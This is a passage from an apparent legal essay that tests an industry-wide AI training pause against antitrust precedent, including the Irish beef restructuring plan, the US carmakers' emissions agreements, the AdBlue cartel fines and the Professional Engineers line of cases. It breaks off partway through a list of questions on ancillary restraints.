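The defendants had also argued that federal officials knew about the programmes and encouraged them. Douglas replied that even if government employees had "winked at them or tacitly approved them", the defendants had no immunity, because Congress had set a specific procedure for getting it. An AI developer whose only protection was informal encouragement from the White House would be in much the same position.

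Developers can argue that *Socony* does not cover a safety pause, because its rule concerns combinations formed to influence prices and a pause has a different purpose. But in later cases, including the football case, courts have put output limits in the same suspect class as price fixing.

### The Irish beef plan

Ireland had too many slaughterhouses. A 1998 study commissioned jointly by the government and the industry concluded that the number of beef processors should fall from 20 to between four and six. A ministerial task force reached similar conclusions the next year and recommended that the industry create a fund to compensate those that closed. In May 2002 the ten largest processors, with about 93 per cent of the market, formed the Beef Industry Development Society (BIDS) to carry this out.

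The European Court of Justice describes the plan in *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society Ltd* (2008). Overcapacity was about 32 per cent, measured at the busiest time of year. The Society (BIDS) wanted to remove about 25 per cent of the industry's capacity, or 420,000 cattle a year, by paying some processors ("goers") to leave. Those that remained ("stayers") would lend BIDS the money, and a levy on the stayers would repay the loans.

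The goers had to put their plants out of use. They could sell equipment only to buyers outside the island of Ireland, or to stayers who would keep it as back-up or spare parts. They also promised not to process beef on the same land for five years, and not to compete in Irish beef processing for two.

Each stayer would pay €2 a head for cattle up to its usual volume and €11 a head above that. A processor that usually slaughtered 50,000 cattle a year and raised this to 60,000 would pay €100,000 on the first 50,000 and €110,000 on the last 10,000. BIDS said the higher rate was the price of acquiring the goers' customers. The judges accepted this but added that the rate would also discourage stayers from growing and might lead some to freeze production.

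BIDS notified Ireland's Competition Authority of the plan, and the Authority went to court to stop it. In 2006 the Irish High Court found that the plan did not break the European ban on anticompetitive agreements, but that it would not have qualified for an exemption if it had. On appeal, the Irish Supreme Court asked the European Court of Justice whether such an agreement was unlawful because of its object alone.

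### Restriction by object

European law prohibits agreements whose "object or effect" is to restrict competition. The rule was then Article 81(1) of the EC Treaty and is now Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. An agreement restricts competition by object if its terms and economic context show that it is harmful by nature. An enforcer who proves this does not have to show that the agreement had any effect on the market. This is close to the American per se rule, except that the companies can still ask for an exemption under a separate paragraph.

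BIDS argued that the category covered only obvious cases such as price fixing, market sharing and limits on total output. It said its plan would not reduce total output, because the stayers could meet all the demand. It added that about 90 per cent of that demand came from outside Ireland, that four big retailers had enough buying power to keep prices down in Ireland, and that the stayers would remain free to set their own prices and production.

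The judges rejected this and found a restriction by object. The plan was meant to change the structure of the market by encouraging competitors to leave, so that the rest could make more money. The judges wrote that each business must decide its own policy independently, and that without the plan these processors could have improved their profits only by competing harder or merging.

The Court of Justice accepted, for the sake of argument, that BIDS had meant only to deal with a crisis and not to restrict competition. It held that this motive was "irrelevant" to whether the agreement had a restrictive object, because an agreement can have such an object even if it also pursues legitimate aims. The two-year and five-year limits on the restrictions made no difference either. Motives and time limits could count, if at all, only towards an exemption.

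BIDS went back to the Irish courts to seek one, but in 2011 it withdrew the claim before the High Court had ruled and agreed to pay a substantial part of the Authority's costs, according to the CCPC's *Beef Industry Development Society investigation* (2011). The plan remains prohibited.

Svetlicinii (2008), in *ECJ's Ruling in Beef Industry Case*, reads the judgment as confirming that restrictions by object go beyond the examples listed in the Treaty. An AI developer therefore could not defend a training pause merely by showing that it is not on the list. The judges have since become more careful with the category. In a 2014 case about a French bank association, according to PYMNTS's *EU* (2014), they criticised a lower court for applying it too readily and sent the case back to have the agreement's actual effects examined. A pause with an unusual design might benefit from that caution, but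 an agreed cut in capacity probably would not. The European Commission (2008) welcomed the beef ruling as confirmation that agreements between competitors to limit capacity or production are among the most serious restrictions.

### The exemptions for fibres and bricks

The Commission had nevertheless allowed a few such agreements, and BIDS relied on two of them. The first concerned synthetic fibres. Some of Europe's largest producers agreed in 1978 to reduce surplus capacity, and a British minister told Parliament that the agreement had met objections (Hansard (1980)). The producers signed another in October 1982. A member of Parliament put the planned cut at half a million tonnes (Hansard (1983)). The Commission exempted the 1982 agreement in 1984, but only until the end of 1985.

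The Dutch brick industry received its exemption on 29 April 1994. According to Konrad (2002), in *Anticompetitive forming of a cartel within the Netherlands brick industry*, the exemption applied only to common bricks, not the more expensive facing bricks. Konrad, a member of the European Parliament, complained that Dutch manufacturers made hardly any common bricks and asked why the Commission had granted it.

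An agreement must meet four conditions to qualify for an exemption. It must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. Consumers must receive a fair share of the benefit. Every restriction in it must be indispensable, and it must not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned. These exemptions were of limited help to BIDS, because a company needs one only if its agreement restricts competition.

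An AI pause would have trouble meeting the first and last conditions. Developers would have to argue that stopping work on better models promotes technical progress, perhaps because safety research would catch up in the meantime. They would also have to explain what competition remained if every leading company had stopped, though they could say that they would still compete on the price and quality of existing models. The fibre producers got an answer in advance, but since 2004 companies have had to judge for themselves whether they meet the conditions, and defend that judgment if challenged.

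### How close the comparison is

Beef processors and AI developers can describe their problem in similar terms. Every processor could see that Ireland had too many plants, but none wanted to be the one to close. A developer may likewise think that the race is too fast but not want to stop first. In both cases, the proposed remedy is an agreement that covers nearly the whole market and replaces rivalry, which is what the European judges objected to. BIDS could cite independent consultants, a government-backed study and a ministerial task force, and the judges did not deny that the crisis was real. They said that companies may not respond to it by agreeing to stop competing, unless they can meet the conditions for an exemption.

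Overcapacity, however, mostly hurts the people who own the capacity, while their customers may enjoy lower prices. Competition also ends it eventually, as the weaker plants close. A dangerous AI model could hurt people who neither built it nor bought it, and competition doesn't tend to remove that danger, because if one developer goes bankrupt, the others keep racing. When judges refuse to rescue an industry from competition, they assume that competition will do the public more good than harm. That assumption is reasonable for beef, but the case for a pause depends on it being wrong for frontier AI.

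This is a good argument for treating a pause differently, but the oil case weakens it. The loss of those reserves would also have been permanent and would have hurt the public, and Douglas still left the remedy to Congress. Developers could reply that the oil companies were trying to raise gasoline prices and that saving the wells was at most a side benefit. The 1978 engineers' case is a more direct obstacle because the defendants there did rely on public safety.

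It is also not obvious that a pause would lose developers money. Training is one of their largest costs, and a joint halt would save them much of it while they continued to sell their existing models. Those models would keep their value for longer because nobody would be releasing better ones, and developers would have less reason to cut prices. They might eventually lose ground to companies that had not joined, but a plaintiff could reasonably argue that a pause would raise members' profits for a while, as the beef plan was meant to do.

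Some versions of a pause would be closer to the beef plan than others. If every developer stops for the same period, no company leaves the industry or is paid to. If the leading developers paid a smaller one to give up frontier training, they would be copying BIDS almost exactly. An agreed fee on computing power above each company's usual level would work like the €11 levy, though it might seem milder than a ban.

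A pause would be easier to undo than the Irish plant closures, which would have been permanent. Developers would keep their chips and staff and could resume training the day the pause ended. In Europe, this would help them only in arguing for an exemption, and in the United States only if a court applied the rule of reason.

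## Carmakers that agreed to hold back emissions technology

Carmakers in the United States and Germany have faced antitrust cases over limits on how fast a technology improved, whereas the coal, oil and beef companies wanted to limit how much they sold. A halt to AI training would also mainly slow progress, so these cases are a closer comparison than production quotas. The comparison is imperfect because the carmakers were delaying equipment that made cars cleaner, while supporters of an AI pause want to delay something they think is dangerous.

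### The smog agreement

In the early 1950s researchers identified the car as a main cause of smog. On 1 July 1955 the American carmakers signed a cross-licensing agreement that let each use the others' patents on pollution controls. They also agreed to exchange technical data through their trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association. According to Time's *Cooperation or Conspiracy*, the federal government had encouraged the companies to develop antipollution devices together.

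Judge Manuel Real of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California described the carmakers' arrangement in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973). Besides sharing what they knew, the companies each agreed, through an engineering committee, not to publish their development data or offer a finished device to the public unless all the others concurred. Any carmaker could therefore veto another's progress. Real thought the cross-licensing agreement was lawful in itself.

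A grand jury investigated for eighteen months and returned no indictment. In January 1969 the Justice Department instead brought a civil suit against General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. The department charged them with conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls, and in buying patents on those controls from outsiders.

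The next year, fifteen states made the same charge in more detail in the State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970). They alleged that the carmakers had agreed to install new equipment only from a common date, and at least three times had agreed to try to delay that date. One device, positive crankcase ventilation, sends gases that leak past the pistons back into the engine to burn. The states said the companies agreed in 1961 not to install it on cars sold outside California until the 1963 model year, although they could have done so a year earlier and some were willing to. The companies then allegedly delayed an improved version that California's pollution board had indicated it would require.

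The states also accused the companies of restricting publicity about their research. A carmaker that advertised a working device would have shown regulators that they could require every carmaker to install one.

### The consent decree

The Justice Department and the carmakers settled after eight months of negotiation. Judge Jesse Curtis of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California approved the consent decree in October 1969, in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970). The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed his judgment in March 1970 without discussing the merits.

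The decree barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators. In August 1981 the Justice Department and the carmakers tried to relax it. A consumer group, the Center for Auto Safety, objected, and that November Curtis set the change aside because the department and the carmakers had skipped the public explanation and comment that the law required (*United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States* (1981)).

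They succeeded a year later. The *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) shows what the Justice Department still wanted to forbid after thirteen years. The carmakers could not conspire to limit the development, manufacture or sale of pollution controls, agree to delay installing them, or restrain each other's individual decisions about when to install them. They also had to license the patents from the old programme royalty-free to anyone who asked. They could still carry out otherwise lawful joint research, and could file joint statements with regulators as long as they did not agree to withhold individual ones. These terms expired after five years.

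AI developers bound by similar terms could study together how to detect deceptive models, but each would have to decide for itself when to train or release its next model, and a pause agreement would prevent that.

### What a settlement proves

Many cities, counties and states had wanted Curtis to reject the decree. If the government won at trial, they could use the judgment in their own suits for treble damages as prima facie evidence, which is enough unless the defendants rebut it. The Clayton Act, a 1914 antitrust statute, does not let plaintiffs use consent decrees this way. The objectors asked at least for an admission of liability, but the carmakers refused to settle on those terms.

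Curtis sided with the Justice Department, partly because it might have lost at trial. Its case rested on "a novel and unadjudicated theory", he wrote, and knowledgeable people disagreed about who would win. Since the decree gave the government substantially everything it could have won, he saw no reason to risk a trial.

A plaintiff suing AI developers therefore can't cite the decree as a ruling that an agreement to slow technology violates Section 1. The later version says the government's complaint stated a valid claim, but both sides had agreed on that wording and nobody had argued against it. The settlement is better evidence of how enforcers think. The Justice Department filed the suit in the last days of the Johnson administration and settled it under Nixon, so the theory had some support in both political parties.

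The states got no ruling on the theory either. An appeals court held in 1973 that they could not recover damages on their citizens' behalf, which left them seeking an order for the carmakers to fit pollution controls to old cars, free or at a reduced price. Real dismissed the suits later that year. He assumed that the companies had agreed to some delay but thought the states were trying to "squeeze a nuisance body into an antitrust form". The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit agreed in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976) that this remedy was unavailable. The states had conceded that the conspiracy was over, that the carmakers were now "competing like crazy", and that the remaining harm was environmental rather than economic. Nobody had asked the court to decide whether the original agreement was illegal.

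### The AdBlue case

Half a century later, the European Commission pursued a similar theory and obtained admissions from carmakers. The case concerned selective catalytic reduction, in which a diesel car injects a urea solution called AdBlue into its exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, held regular technical meetings about it, according to EU Reporter's *Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition in emission cleaning*. Autocar's *EU fines BMW, VW for colluding with Daimler on emissions tech* places the collusion between 2009 and 2014.

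Among other things, the companies agreed to limit the size of the AdBlue tank. A car with a small tank has to use the fluid sparingly or refill often, so the agreement also limited how thoroughly the cars cleaned their exhaust. According to CarExpert's *BMW, Volkswagen fined by the EU for collusion*, the carmakers said they wanted a "customer-friendly AdBlue filling infrastructure".

The agreement was illegal whether or not the cars broke emission limits. Margrethe Vestager, then the European Commission's competition chief, said that the companies had the technology to cut emissions further than the law required and had avoided competing to use its full potential. This charge is easier to bring under European law than under American law, because Article 101(1) lists agreements that limit or control "technical development" among its examples of prohibited agreements, alongside those that limit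 production. The Commission treated the conduct as a restriction by object, the same category as the Irish beef plan.

The European Commission announced fines of €875,189,000 on 8 July 2021. The Volkswagen group owed €502 million and BMW about €373 million, according to La Prensa Latina's *EU fines BMW and Volkswagen 875 million euros for breaching antitrust rules*. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. All three groups admitted their part and settled, which reduced the fines. Kramer Levin's *Car emissions case* notes that the Commission took off a further 20 per cent for every carmaker.

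That last discount reflected how unusual the case was. The Commission had never before found that collusion to limit technical development amounted to a cartel, according to Ashurst's *The car emission cleaning cartel*. BMW called the case "uncharted territory" and complained that the Commission had calculated the fine much as it would for a classic cartel, even though the case involved no agreement on prices or territories. AI developers who now agreed to slow their work would be unlikely to get a discount for novelty.

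Vestager said the case was about "how legitimate technical cooperation went wrong". The Commission told the carmakers that they could legitimately standardise the neck of the AdBlue tank, discuss quality standards for the fluid, and jointly develop software to control the dose. The AI equivalents might be a common format for reporting test results, shared definitions of dangerous capabilities, and jointly written monitoring software, none of which determines how good any company's product will be.

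The decision is stronger evidence than the American decree because it contains a formal finding of illegality that the companies accepted. But it is an enforcer's decision in a settled case, and the carmakers never challenged the theory in court. It would not bind an American judge, who has no list of prohibited agreements to consult and would have to decide whether to treat a limit on progress like a limit on output.

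### How slower progress hurts buyers

Companies compete on quality as well as price. A carmaker with a cleaner engine may win buyers who care about pollution, and its rivals then have to improve their own engines or lose those buyers. If they all agree on how clean their engines will be, buyers cannot choose a cleaner one. According to DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021), Vestager complained that the German companies had denied consumers the chance to buy less polluting cars.

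An agreement on timing also takes away the reward for being first. Suppose one AI developer would release a better programming model in March, and a rival would release a still better one in June. The first developer hurries because it would have three months to win customers before the rival's release. If both agree to release nothing before December, customers wait nine months longer for the first model and six months longer for the second. Neither developer gains by finishing early, so both have less reason to spend money on doing so. The models released in December might even be worse than those customers would have had by then without the agreement.

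This second loss depends on how long the agreement lasts. The American carmakers' veto covered every new device for about fourteen years, so no company could count on a head start. With a single six-month halt to training, developers would still compete before and after it, and they might use the time to prepare. A capability ceiling with no end date would be closer to the carmakers' arrangement.

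This harm can occur without a rise in prices, and prices may even fall. The Ninth Circuit judges presumed that the carmakers would have passed the cost of pollution controls on to buyers, so people who bought cars without those controls probably paid a little less for a dirtier car. A chatbot subscriber would have a simpler complaint during a pause, because they would pay the same monthly fee for a model that competition would already have replaced. The subscribers who sued in *Buist v. Anthropic* in 2026 rely on this theory of harm.

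### What would have happened otherwise

Customers who want damages have to reconstruct the missing progress, and so does anyone who has to prove harm under the rule of reason.

In the smog case, the states asked for an order tied to the date by which effective devices would have existed "but for" the conspiracy, and their evidence for such a date was fairly promising. They could point to a finished device, companies that had been willing to install it, and a comparison between markets. By their account, new cars had crankcase ventilation from the 1961 model year in California but only from 1963 elsewhere, and the improved, closed version came to California in 1964 and to the rest of the country in 1968. California's regulations explain part of these gaps, but the comparison still shows that the carmakers could build the equipment in quantity years before most Americans got it.

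Even so, the states eventually agreed that they would not try to prove any specific delay.

A plaintiff in an AI case would look for similar evidence. Internal schedules would show when a developer had planned to start a training run, and chip orders would show its planned size. If a developer outside the agreement kept working, its releases would give some idea of what the others could have achieved. Past models' test scores would also show a trend, but that trend would be weak evidence of what customers would have paid for the next improvement.

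The strength of this evidence depends on the stage at which the developer paused. A developer that withholds a finished model has already tested it, so the plaintiff can compare it directly with the one on sale. If the developer never began the training run, both sides' experts have to guess how the model would have turned out, and the developer can also argue that it might have failed its safety tests and stayed off the market anyway.

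### A cleaner car and a more dangerous model

AI developers could reply that the carmakers held back a safety improvement, while a pause would hold back the hazard itself. The closest parallel would be if carmakers had agreed in 1961 not to build more powerful engines until pollution controls worked. That agreement might have made the air cleaner, but it would also have stopped them from competing on engine power, which buyers wanted.

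The wording of Section 1 does not distinguish a restraint on catalysts from a restraint on engines. Article 101(1) refers to technical development without distinguishing beneficial development from harmful development. Enforcers have also looked at agreements that would have made vehicles cleaner. The Federal Trade Commission investigated truck makers that dealt jointly with California over emissions in the Clean Truck Partnership.

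The rulings against the states make the developers' position harder to defend. Real wrote that the antitrust laws aim to preserve free competition, "no more and no less", and both courts refused to use them to reduce air pollution. If the courts would not count pollution as part of the harm, an AI developer will struggle to have public safety counted as a benefit. The judges were deciding only what remedy the states could have, as a developer might point out, but their reasoning about the statute's purpose was broader.

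Real also thought the smog conspiracy was hardly aimed at the marketplace, because the states had not accused the companies of restraining competition in cars themselves. That reasoning does not excuse a pause. Capability is the main thing AI customers pay for, so an agreement to limit it restrains competition in the product itself.

Developers could answer that neither car case decides what happens when competition itself creates the danger, and a judge could reasonably agree. In both cases, more competition would have served buyers as well as the public, so the enforcers never had to choose between them. Developers could also argue that a pause would redirect competition rather than suppress it, if they remained free to compete on safety research and publish the results. The carmakers, by contrast, restrained their safety work while competing freely in everything else. Ashurst notes that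 European law can permit competitors to cooperate on sustainability when the cooperation is pro-competitive and not a cover for a cartel. A pause might qualify on similar grounds if its members could show that it benefits their customers.

How well these answers work depends on separating safety from capability, which is difficult in AI. A newer model may be better at refusing to help an attacker because it better understands what the attacker wants. A halt to training could then delay safety improvements along with capability gains, and the plaintiff could say that the developers had done what the carmakers did. Under Alaga and Schuett's plan, developers would also stop publishing related research after a failed test. This might keep a dangerous method from people who would misuse it, but it would resemble the carmakers' limits on publicity unless developers could still share safety findings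 freely.

The difference between withholding a safety device and withholding a dangerous product therefore seems unlikely to keep a pause outside Section 1 or Article 101(1). It matters more to whether enforcers sue, and to how the developers could justify the pause if a court is willing to consider their justification. Private plaintiffs would have less reason than enforcers to refrain from suing.

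## The engineers' case: can safety justify less competition?

Competitors have argued before that the public would be safer if they competed less. The leading example is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), in which engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by saying that cheap engineering was dangerous. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the trial judge did not need to find out whether this was true. AI developers defending a pause would have to explain why their case is different.

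### The ban on competitive bidding

The Society had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of them consulting engineers who worked on projects such as bridges, airports and factories. From July 1964, its code of ethics forbade members to give a customer any price information that would allow a comparison with other engineers. The customer had to choose an engineer by background and reputation before discussing a fee. If they couldn't agree on one, the customer could start again with another engineer. An engineer whose customer insisted on bids had to withdraw.

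The government sued in 1972. The Society admitted the facts but argued that the ban was reasonable. It said that designing an economical structure takes more testing and calculation than designing a wasteful one, so engineers who bid low to win a job would skimp on the design and the customer would pay more for the building. It also said that customers would tend to hire the lowest bidder regardless of skill, which would endanger the public.

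The trial judge found the ban unlawful on its face and made no finding on whether bidding had ever led to dangerous work. The Supreme Court took the case to decide whether the judge should have looked at the evidence on that question first.

### Why the Court would not weigh safety

Justice Stevens called the engineers' argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". He explained that the rule of reason does not let courts consider every reasonable argument for a restraint, only whether the agreement promotes or suppresses competition. The engineers' ban could improve their work only by keeping fees up, so their defence confirmed that it suppressed price competition.

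Stevens did not deny that bidding might sometimes be dangerous. An individual engineer could refuse to name a fee before understanding the job, and a customer could sensibly care more about quality than price. But the engineers could not jointly make that decision for every customer.

He also refused to make an exception for dangerous products. Cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm, so such an exception would practically repeal the statute. Congress had already judged that competition leads to better goods as well as cheaper ones. People who thought their industry was different had to ask Congress for an exemption, as farm cooperatives and insurers had done.

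The Society also argued that the ban affected only the timing of competition, because customers could still bargain over the fee later. Stevens answered that bargaining with one engineer is not competition among several, and that the effect on competition was what mattered in any case. AI developers could easily make the same argument about a temporary pause, and theirs would be stronger than the engineers' because they would compete with each other again afterward. They would still have to justify the competition lost in the meantime.

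The Society also pointed out that Congress had told federal agencies to choose engineers in much the way the Society recommended. Stevens replied that one buyer's decision not to seek bids does not entitle sellers to impose that decision on all other buyers. So if the US government refused to buy models above some level of capability, developers still could not agree to withhold them from everyone else.

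The court order against the Society also barred it from adopting any official opinion or guideline implying that competitive bidding was unethical. The Supreme Court upheld this over a free-speech objection, with Chief Justice Burger dissenting on that point. If the Frontier Model Forum lost a case over a pause, a judge might similarly stop it from declaring racing unethical in its guidelines, though its members could still lobby for a law.

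### How much the case decided

Eight justices took part, and all agreed that the ban was illegal. Stevens's discussion of the rule of reason received only five votes, including his own. Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, thought the ban was too broad because it stopped a customer from consulting several engineers at once, even if the customer had given all of them complete information about the project. Blackmun would have left open whether a court could ever count "benefits other than increased competition" in judging a profession's rules. He gave the example of minimum standards of competence for doctors, which may be important even if they reduce the number of doctors.

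On a narrow reading, the engineers lost because they banned all bidding when a more limited rule would have dealt with the danger. The appeals court had told the Society that it could propose a guideline aimed at deceptively low bids. AI developers could argue that a pause limited to models with a proven dangerous capability is the kind of limited rule the engineers should have proposed.

This reading is hard to accept because the majority upheld the judgment even though nobody had determined whether bidding was dangerous. They must have thought the defence would fail even if the engineers were right about the facts. The broad language was therefore part of the reasoning that decided the case, and a lower court could not easily ignore it.

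### The later cases

The U.S. Supreme Court heard a similar argument about patients' health in *Federal Trade Commission v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986). Dental insurers wanted to see x-rays so that they could pay for the least expensive adequate treatment, and a group of Indiana dentists agreed not to send them. The dentists argued that insurers relying on x-rays alone would refuse to pay for treatment that patients needed.

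The justices unanimously rejected this as a matter of law, quoting the engineers' case, but they also looked at the evidence. The FTC had considered the dentists' claim and found no evidence that the insurers' reviews had harmed anyone. Justice White wrote that even if concern for patients could justify such a restraint "under some circumstances", the dentists had not proved their claim. A developer's lawyer would quote that passage, but White was only assuming for the sake of argument that such a justification could exist.

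The dentists also argued that the insurers' use of x-rays broke Indiana law. White answered that competitors may not collude to prevent a practice merely because it is unlawful. Developers therefore could not defend an agreement to pause by showing that the next model would have violated a safety statute, though each would still have to obey the statute.

*Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) is a worse precedent for developers, because the U.S. Supreme Court assumed that the boycott by Washington's criminal defence lawyers had done some good. Justice Stevens accepted for the sake of argument that the old fees were unreasonably low and that higher ones had given poor defendants better representation. He held that this made no difference, because judges do not assess "the social utility or political wisdom of price-fixing agreements". The city paid the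 fees, so the defendants who benefited were not the paying customers. Developers would also be claiming a benefit for people who aren't their customers.

All nine justices, including Blackmun and Rehnquist, joined that part of the opinion, which repeated Stevens's 1978 statement that the Sherman Act "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad". Blackmun and Rehnquist may have seen a strike over fees as different from a professional standard, but the broad language now had more than the five votes it had in 1978.

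The dentists' association in *California Dental Assn v. FTC* (1999) did better. It restricted how its members could advertise discounts and the quality of their work. The U.S. Department of Justice complained in its brief that the association treated almost any claim about quality as likely to mislead, including the word "quality" itself. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a lower court had condemned the restrictions too quickly. The restrictions might have prevented misleading claims that distort the market, and judges could not dismiss such a plausible explanation without a closer look.

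This gives defendants a better chance of a hearing, but it doesn't change what they have to prove. The dentists' explanation was about competition, because patients choose better when they can trust the advertisements. The Federalist Society's *Narrow Victory For Dentists In Supreme Court has Limited Significance* also gives a narrow interpretation of the decision, noting that courts can still condemn some restraints without proof of market power.

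In *Alston*, the NCAA asked for lenient treatment partly because it served the non-commercial aims of higher education. According to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court to NCAA* (2021), the justices rejected this argument and wrote that the Sherman Act rests on "one assumption alone", that competition is the best way to allocate resources. The decision was unanimous (Education Week, 2021). The Court also repeated that anyone who wants an exemption because of an industry's special characteristics should ask Congress. The 1978 rule has therefore survived for more than forty years.

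### Why a pause seems to fail the same test

Supporters of a pause usually say that developers are in a race that makes them careless. Amanda Askell and colleagues, whom Felstead quotes, call this a collective action problem, in which every developer would be better off if all of them cooperated, but each believes that it gains by defecting. The engineers argued in much the same way that each of them was under pressure to cut corners because the others might, and that the remedy was to agree to compete less.

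The same could be said of almost any cartel. Sellers in a price war would all be better off if they stopped, but each has a reason to keep cutting prices. Antitrust law forbids them to agree to stop, because their customers benefit from the lower prices.

A pause also makes people safer by suppressing competition, which is how the engineers' bidding ban was supposed to work. The pause would fail if developers kept competing to train more capable models. The developers' explanation of why a pause works would therefore help a plaintiff prove harm to competition.

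Felstead raises this objection in the June 2026 article. He doubts that developers could count on a safety defence even if they escaped the per se rule, and he expects judges to resist the claim that one industry is too dangerous for competition. The 2025 paper focused more on how a pause might escape the per se rule. It suggested that an independent auditor and objective tests might support an analogy with products, like football matches, that cannot exist without coordination. But the engineers lost under the rule of reason, so developers who escaped the per se rule could still lose.

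The objection seems right when developers defend a flat halt only by saying that racing is dangerous. It has much less force against joint testing or sharing accident reports, which Felstead thinks are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns. Developers can do those things and still compete as hard as before.

### Harm to people outside the market

Stevens trusted competition to produce safe products because customers can choose among offers and weigh safety against price. But if a company buys a cheap, unsafe AI model and an attacker uses it to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients had no chance to choose a safer one. Felstead thinks there may be merit in treating frontier AI as different in kind because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside the transaction.

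But the engineers' work could also hurt people who had not hired them, such as drivers crossing a bridge. Stevens mentioned harm to "the public at large" when he refused to make an exception for dangerous products.

Developers would have to rely on the scale of the harm to distinguish their case from the engineers'. The owner of a bridge may have to compensate the victims if it collapses, so the owner has a reason to pay for a careful engineer. No company could compensate the victims of a catastrophe that killed millions of people, and nobody could learn from the mistake in time to prevent it. This difference undermines the assumption that buyers will demand enough safety. Yet Stevens did not make his rule depend on how bad the harm might be, and he accepted that competition might occasionally produce bad results. The scale of the harm is probably the best argument for a pause on the merits,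 but it has very little support in the cases, and a judge who accepted it as a defence would be making new law.

### Trust and demand

Developers could argue instead that a disaster would damage the market. If one company's model caused a serious accident, customers might stop trusting any AI model, and careful developers would lose sales along with the careless one. A pause that prevented the accident might increase sales in the long run.

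This argument fits existing doctrine better because it is about what customers will buy. The U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *National Collegiate Athletic Assn. v. Alston* (2021) that the trial judge considered whether the NCAA's pay rules preserved demand for college sport. She found that one part of those rules, the ban on unlimited payments unrelated to education, might do so.

The judge was much less impressed by the rest of the NCAA's case. Its only economist on consumer demand had not studied any standard measure of it, and had interviewed people connected with college sport whom the defence lawyers had chosen. The athletes' experts showed that demand had grown even as the NCAA allowed new kinds of compensation. A plaintiff in an AI case would look for similar evidence, such as sales that kept rising after earlier safety scandals.

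The argument would also sound odd coming from developers who had publicly said they were pausing to avoid losing control of AI. Losing customers is a much smaller concern, and the plaintiff would ask why nobody had mentioned it before the lawsuit.

### Safety as part of quality

Stevens listed safety, along with quality, service and durability, among the elements of a bargain that competition improves. Developers might argue that a pause also improves the product, because it gives them time to make their models safer. But the Indiana dentists also thought they were protecting quality, and White told them that they could not decide for their customers what those customers needed. A business that wants the most capable model available, and accepts the risk, could say the same to AI developers.

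A better version of the argument is that customers can't see how carefully a model was tested. Suppose two companies sell similar programming models, and one has spent an extra six months testing for dangerous behaviour. If customers can't tell, the careful company can't charge more for the extra testing and may eventually stop doing it. An agreement to run the same tests and publish the results would let customers compare the models, which would give both companies a reason to compete on safety. *California Dental* supports this kind of reasoning, which justifies the tests but not a halt to training. A short delay while the tests finish might be defensible if it counts as an ancillary restraint.

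Stevens also noted in 1978 that courts had upheld some marketing restrictions that protected the public. Developers might cite this if they agreed to sell a model with advanced biological skills only to customers they had vetted. But he limited this in a footnote to restrictions with no anticompetitive effect, and the case he cited concerned one manufacturer's control over its own products. A halt among competitors would have an anticompetitive effect and would involve more than one company.

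### Professional standards

White wrote in the Indiana case that the Court had been slow to condemn professional associations' rules as illegal per se. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* gives these cases their most generous reading and proposes a code of ethics for AI engineers. The proposal depends on the Court's reluctance to condemn such rules per se, and the code would still have to survive the rule of reason.

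The engineers' case is an awkward precedent for that proposal because it too concerned an engineers' code of ethics defended on safety grounds. Stevens allowed that ethical norms may "regulate and promote" competition, and a duty to tell customers about known hazards would probably qualify. To uphold a ban on working on larger models, a court would have to count safety as a benefit in its own right. The Third Circuit came close to doing this in *Brown University*, but that case involved nonprofit universities giving money away. Companies that sell AI models would need the Supreme Court to take up the question Blackmun left open in 1978 and answer it in their favour.

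## The Three Tenors case: can a pause be part of a joint venture?

The engineers had no joint project, only an agreement not to bid against each other. AI developers could attach a pause to a joint project, such as a shared safety laboratory, and defend the pause as an ancillary restraint. PolyGram, a record company, made a similar argument about a ten-week moratorium that accompanied a joint album. PolyGram lost even though the FTC accepted that the album was an "otherwise legal joint venture".

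### From partnerships to moving vans

People who go into business together usually have to limit competition among themselves. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Addyston Pipe & Steel Co.* (1898), Judge William Howard Taft condemned a group of pipe makers for dividing up customers, because their agreement served no common business. But he thought the law should encourage the promises partners often make not to run rival businesses on the side, because these promises secure each partner's whole effort for the firm.

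According to Werden's *The Ancillary Restraints Doctrine after Dagher* (2007), lawyers made little of this distinction until Robert Bork took it up in 1959. Bork later applied it as a judge in *Rothery Storage & Van Co v. Atlas Van Lines Inc* (1986). Atlas gave local moving firms training, equipment and a national brand, and some of them used these to win long-distance jobs for themselves. Atlas told them to move that business into separate companies or stop being its agents. Bork thought this was a sensible answer to free riding, since Atlas would have spent less on the shared services if its own competitors were getting them cheaply. The Supreme Court later used Atlas in *Alston* as its example of a venture too small to do harm.

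In *United States v. Topco Associates* (1972), however, the Supreme Court held that it was illegal per se for about 25 supermarket chains to agree to sell their shared house brand only in assigned territories. Bork considered the decision effectively overruled, and Judge Richard Posner called it and similar cases "dead as dodos". But as Werden points out, the Supreme Court has never suggested that *Topco* is bad law.

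### The questions a court would ask

Two recent appeals show how judges use the test. In *Aya Healthcare Services v. AMN Healthcare* (2021), AMN, an agency that supplies travelling nurses to hospitals, had more work than it could fill. It passed some to Aya, another agency, on condition that Aya not solicit AMN's employees. The Ninth Circuit held that this condition was ancillary. In *Leinani Deslandes v. McDonald's USA LLC* (2023), workers challenged a rule that stopped McDonald's restaurants from hiring each other's staff. The trial judge called the rule ancillary and dismissed the case, but the Seventh Circuit revived it.

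A court considering a pause would probably ask the following:

1. Do the companies have a legitimate joint project apart from the restraint? AMN and Aya did, because they were jointly supplying nurses to hospitals that were short of them.
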